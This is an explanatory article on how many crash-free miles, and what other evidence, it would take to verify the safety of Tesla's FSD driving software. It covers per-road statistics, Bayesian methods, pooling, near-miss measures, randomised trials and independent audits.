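The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one per 92 million miles. Three times that distance is 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph.

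Even then, the driving would show only that the cars were no worse than people, and only if nobody had died. Showing an improvement takes far more driving, because chance can easily hide the difference between two similar rates. Over a billion miles, human drivers would have about 11 deaths and cars that were 20% safer would have about nine, but chance commonly moves such counts by three either way. Over 11 billion miles, the expected numbers are 124 and 99, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

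It takes less driving to verify the rate of more frequent events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a police-reported crash to show that it matches human drivers on such crashes, and 65 million miles to show a 20% improvement. They add that the human benchmark also changes, since the American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

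Kalra and Paddock wrote about small fleets of prototypes. Tesla's customers have since driven on the scale that RAND described, but this doesn't settle RAND's question, because people supervised the driving and Tesla publishes no death rate.

### Tesla's European test miles

In its summary for European regulators, Tesla cites 793,000 miles of test driving without a collision caused by FSD. By the rule of three, the rate of such collisions could still be as high as one per 264,000 miles. That is two and a half times the rate Tesla gives for the average American driver, one per 660,000 miles, so these miles are too few to show that FSD is as safe as that driver. Tesla's newer total of 993,940 miles lowers the upper limit only to one per 331,000 miles.

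The limits are much weaker for each class of road. This table compares them with the major collisions of Europeans who drive Teslas by hand:

| Road class | Test miles on FSD | Upper limit on FSD's collision rate | Rate in manual driving | Crash-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 550,000 | One per 183,000 miles | One per 8.5 million miles | 26 million |
| Arterial | 150,000 | One per 50,000 | One per 4.0 million | 12 million |
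| Urban collector | 240,000 | One per 80,000 | One per 2.2 million | 6.6 million |
| Local access | 60,000 | One per 20,000 | One per 1.6 million | 4.8 million |

None of this suggests that FSD crashes every 20,000 miles on local streets. Tesla's record of zero collisions is the best possible for its length, but it is too short. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly people looked for harm whenever a count is zero. Tesla counts only collisions "due to" FSD, and outsiders can't check how it decided which ones qualified.

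### One mile of road

If 1,000 cars on FSD each drive a one-mile street once a day, together they cover 365,000 miles a year. Showing that their rate is no worse than one major collision per 660,000 miles would take 1.98 million miles without a major collision, or 5.4 years of driving.

A single collision, even one caused by another driver, would extend the test to 3.1 million miles, or 8.6 years. A good system could easily have one. If FSD had one major collision every 5.5 million miles, Tesla's fleet-wide figure from July, it would have a 30% chance of at least one in 1.98 million miles.

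The benchmark is also lenient because it includes tow-away crashes. On local access roads in North America, people driving Teslas with active safety features have about one major collision per million miles. Showing that FSD matches them would take three million crash-free miles, or 8.2 years.

Few streets carry 1,000 FSD cars a day. In the year to February 2026, American and Canadian customers drove about 12 million miles a day on FSD. The US alone has roughly four million miles of public road, so the average mile carried at most three FSD cars a day. At three cars a day, verification would take 1,800 years instead of 5.4.

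### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the software, the street and the traffic stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agrees with Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. The contributor still finds best-case calculations useful because they show when claims of great safety are based on far too little evidence.

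FSD went from version 12.3.3 to version 14 in about a year and a half, with many smaller releases in between. If each major version lasted a year, cars would drive 365,000 miles on the street with it, enough to rule out only rates above one collision per 122,000 miles. With a release that lasted a month, they would drive about 30,000 miles, enough to rule out only rates above one per 10,000 miles.

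Some engineers would restart the testing after every software update. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on designing verifiable self-driving cars, argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires tests on the same version of the software. That rule is too strict for an update that changes only the map display, but it is more reasonable when Tesla retrains FSD's neural network, since retraining can change how the car drives on any road.

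There is a middle way, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only what they can defend before the road test, such as 90% confidence that the car meets a strict safety target. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If the target is far stricter than the claim being tested, the result after n crash-free miles is roughly

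confidence = θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−pn)),

where θ is the starting confidence and p is the crash rate that the assessor wants to rule out. With 90% starting confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues need 69 million miles without a death instead of RAND's 275 million. With only 10% starting confidence, they need 476 million.

They also calculate how far an old version's miles count towards a new one. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of the old miles count. At 99% confidence, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. Applied to the one-mile street, the same method gives these distances:

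| Starting point | Crash-free miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge (the rule of three) | 1.98 million | 5.4 years |
| 90% confidence that FSD is 100 times safer than the benchmark | 500,000 | 16 months |
| A new version after that, with 99% confidence that it is no worse | 140,000 more | 4.5 months |
| A new version after that, with 80% confidence that it is no worse | 1.2 million more | 3.4 years |

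The starting confidence is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but FSD's core is a neural network, which nobody can verify that way. Former employees say past updates made some driving behaviours worse, so 99% confidence that a new version is no worse on any street would be hard to defend.

### Pooling similar roads

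Pooling data from similar roads provides miles much faster, but it can hide a dangerous road. A hundred streets like this one would supply 1.98 million miles in 20 days. Suppose FSD has no collisions on 99 of them but misreads a junction on the last, where it crashes every 20,000 miles. The pooled rate would be one collision per two million miles, three times better than the benchmark, even though the rate on that last street is 33 times worse than the benchmark.

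In Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe, FSD passed 94% of highway exits overall, but that average appears to combine one exit that FSD often got wrong with others that it handled almost perfectly. The daytime results come in six groups, apparently one for each city. FSD failed 26 of 113 attempts in one group and none of 507 in the other five combined. The number of attempts suggests that all 113 were at the same exit.

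A fault this severe soon becomes obvious to anyone who looks at each road separately. The imaginary bad street would have a collision about every 20 days, so discovering that a road is very dangerous may take weeks, although proving that one is safe takes years.

Statisticians can also pool partially, by blending each road's record with the average for similar roads:

estimated rate = (collisions on this road + m × w) ÷ (miles on this road + w)

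Here m is the group's average rate and w is the weight given to that average, measured in miles. w should be larger when the roads in the group are more alike. Suppose the street has two collisions in a year, the group averages 0.6 per million miles, and w is five million miles. The street's raw rate is 5.5 per million miles, but the blended estimate is 0.93. The two collisions are a good reason to inspect the street, but not to conclude that FSD is nine times as dangerous there as the group average.

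Tesla already has enough miles for broad categories of road. If FSD halves the rate of major collisions on local access roads, and the rate for manual driving is already known, Tesla would need about 19 million miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Customers drove that far on such roads in about ten weeks of 2025, while driving that far on the single street would take 53 years. RAND's formula would give only 12 million miles because it uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

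Narrower categories soon have too few miles to verify safety. Tesla's European submission includes only 82 million FSD miles on local access roads in 2025. If 2% of those miles were in snow, a third of the snowy miles were after dark, and customers drove equal shares of those on four software versions, each version would have 137,000 miles on dark, snowy local roads. Even if a version had no collisions in those miles, the upper limit on its collision rate would be one per 46,000 miles.

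### What the alternatives require

Researchers have several ways to learn more from the same driving, or to avoid waiting for crashes. Tesla holds most of the data they would need:

| Method | Data needed | Who holds the data | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss measures | Emergency braking, hard braking and takeovers, by place and software version | Tesla | Rivals could see where FSD struggles, and exact places and times could identify drivers |
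| Fixed-route tests | Logs and video from repeated drives | Whoever runs the test | The cameras film passers-by |
| Simulation | Recordings of real scenes and a working copy of FSD | Tesla | The software is a trade secret |
| Insurance claims | Claims matched to the driving mode at the time | Insurers have the claims, and Tesla has the mode | Matching requires personal details, and insurers guard their loss data |
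| Same drivers with FSD on and off | Each car's miles and crashes by mode, road and time | Tesla | The records show where a household goes |
| Randomised access | Random allocation of FSD, and all later miles and crashes | Tesla | Owners must consent, and Tesla may lose sales |
| Independent audit | Raw telemetry, including crash video | Tesla | All of the privacy and trade-secret objections above |

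### Do near misses predict crashes?

Even near misses can be slow to accumulate on one road. Measuring a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 events by Kalra and Paddock's formula. On the street with 1,000 FSD cars a day, the wait would be:

| Event | FSD's rate | Time to record 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Major collision | 0.6 per million miles | 440 years |
| Automatic emergency braking | 56 per million miles | 4.7 years |
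| Critical disengagement | One per 1,950 miles | 6 months |
| Braking at 3 metres per second squared or more | 3.1 per 1,000 miles | 1 month |

The disengagement rate comes from volunteers using version 14, and the other rates come from Tesla's North American data. Hard braking is quick to measure but is a weak indicator of danger, since the car may be stopping sensibly for a light that has just changed.

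Emergency braking is a more plausible warning sign of crashes, and Tesla's data partly support this. For both FSD and manual driving, the four road classes rank in the same order by emergency braking as by major collisions. But emergency braking is a poor way to compare FSD with human drivers. On local access roads, emergency braking is 84% less frequent with FSD on, while major collisions are only 40% less frequent. Of the four road classes, local access roads have the largest reduction in emergency braking and the smallest in major collisions.

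Automatic braking is also a poor guide to how major collisions differ between continents. On local access roads, manually driven Teslas brake automatically 90% more often per mile in Europe than in North America, yet they have 38% fewer major collisions.

Emergency braking is therefore a more reliable measure for comparing versions of FSD on similar roads than for comparing FSD with human drivers. Tesla could test this measure further by checking whether the roads with the most emergency braking in one year have the most collisions in the next. Falling disengagement rates need similar caution, and Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating them to support safety claims.

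### Route tests, simulation and insurance claims

Outsiders can run a fixed-route test without Tesla's cooperation, because they need only a car and a trained driver. If FSD passes through a junction 300 times without a failure, its failure rate there is probably below one in 100. A test of that size would expose a fault like the one at the European exit, but not a collision that happens once in 660,000 miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that a company could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads. Independent testers should therefore choose difficult routes, and keep them secret so that Tesla can't prepare for them.

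Simulation is most useful for software updates. Tesla could store 10,000 real passes through a junction and run every new version through all of them before release. The same 2017 paper describes a larger idea, which is to drive tens of billions of miles in a virtual world. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls replayed interventions model-dependent, and the virtual miles would be too, because the results would be only as good as the simulator. One way to check the simulator would be to predict crash rates on real roads that its developers had never used, then compare the predictions with the actual rates.

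Insurance claims would add data on injuries, which Tesla's sensors can't record. Koopman suggests that Tesla could use data from its own insurance business to estimate injury and death rates. He also points to IIHS figures that show unimpressive injury and medical losses for Teslas, but those figures cover all driving, so they can't isolate FSD. An insurer knows which car crashed and when, but would need Tesla's telemetry to find out whether FSD was in use and what class of road the car was on. Tesla could match claims to telemetry for its own policyholders, though they may not be typical owners.

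### The same drivers, with and without FSD

Simple counts are enough to compare each car with itself, with FSD on and off. Suppose 1,000 Teslas have each had one major collision, and each had driven 40% of its miles on FSD. If FSD made no difference, about 400 of the collisions should have happened with FSD on. If only 250 did, FSD halved the collision rate per mile ((250/750) ÷ (400/600) = 0.5).

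The comparison becomes stronger if researchers also match the road, hour and weather. They could study commuters who drive the same route every morning and use FSD on only some days. This would still not account for every reason drivers choose to use FSD. A driver may switch it on because they slept badly, and owners who have a frightening moment on FSD may stop using it. But Tesla already records most of the data this study needs, and the result would be much more convincing than a comparison of fleet averages.

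Randomised access would deal with the remaining differences. Tesla could offer a year of free FSD to a random half of a large group of willing owners who don't subscribe, then count every major collision in both halves. The count would have to include manual driving, because otherwise the drivers' choice of when to use FSD would bias the result again.

Such a trial would have to be large. If owners with free access used FSD for 30% of their miles, and it halved their crash rate during those miles, their overall crash rate would fall by only 15%. Manually driven Teslas have about one major collision every two million miles. At that rate, the trial would need around 110,000 cars in each half, each driven 12,000 miles over a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

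This experiment is feasible because Tesla has more than three million cars in the US and has already given free trials of FSD across North America. Tesla could also randomise the order in which cars receive an update, then compare the old and new versions fairly while both are on the road. Neither experiment would produce enough crashes to judge FSD's safety on a single street.

### An auditor with the raw data

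All of these studies would be more credible if someone other than Tesla could check the records, and that person would need more than totals. Salako and Muhammad show why with the example of a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes, and that makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. The errors could be four needless interventions or four missed dangers, and an assessor who doesn't know which can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious.

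They recommend that each record include the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data needed to judge the decision afterwards. An American field trial of connected cars is a precedent. It recorded vehicle data ten times a second, along with video, and analysts later labelled the road layout, manoeuvre, light and weather.

An auditor of FSD could work in five steps:

1. Define the road categories and what counts as a collision before seeing any results.
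2. Check Tesla's mileage against independent odometer readings.
3. Search police and insurance records for crashes that are missing from the telemetry.
4. Review a random sample of crashes, with FSD on and off, to check that Tesla assigned them correctly.
5. Publish the miles and crashes for every category, including the unfavourable ones.

RDW did some of this work in its unpublished review of Tesla's European evidence. A university, as ETSC has proposed, or an insurers' institute could do the work if a regulator chose the institution and Tesla could not block publication.

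The auditor could protect Tesla's trade secrets by analysing the data on Tesla's own computers under a confidentiality agreement and taking away only the totals. Privacy is harder to protect when the question concerns a particular road, because a published record of one crash on a named street at a given hour could identify the driver. The auditor could instead publish rates for classes of road and report dangerous individual streets to the regulator in confidence.
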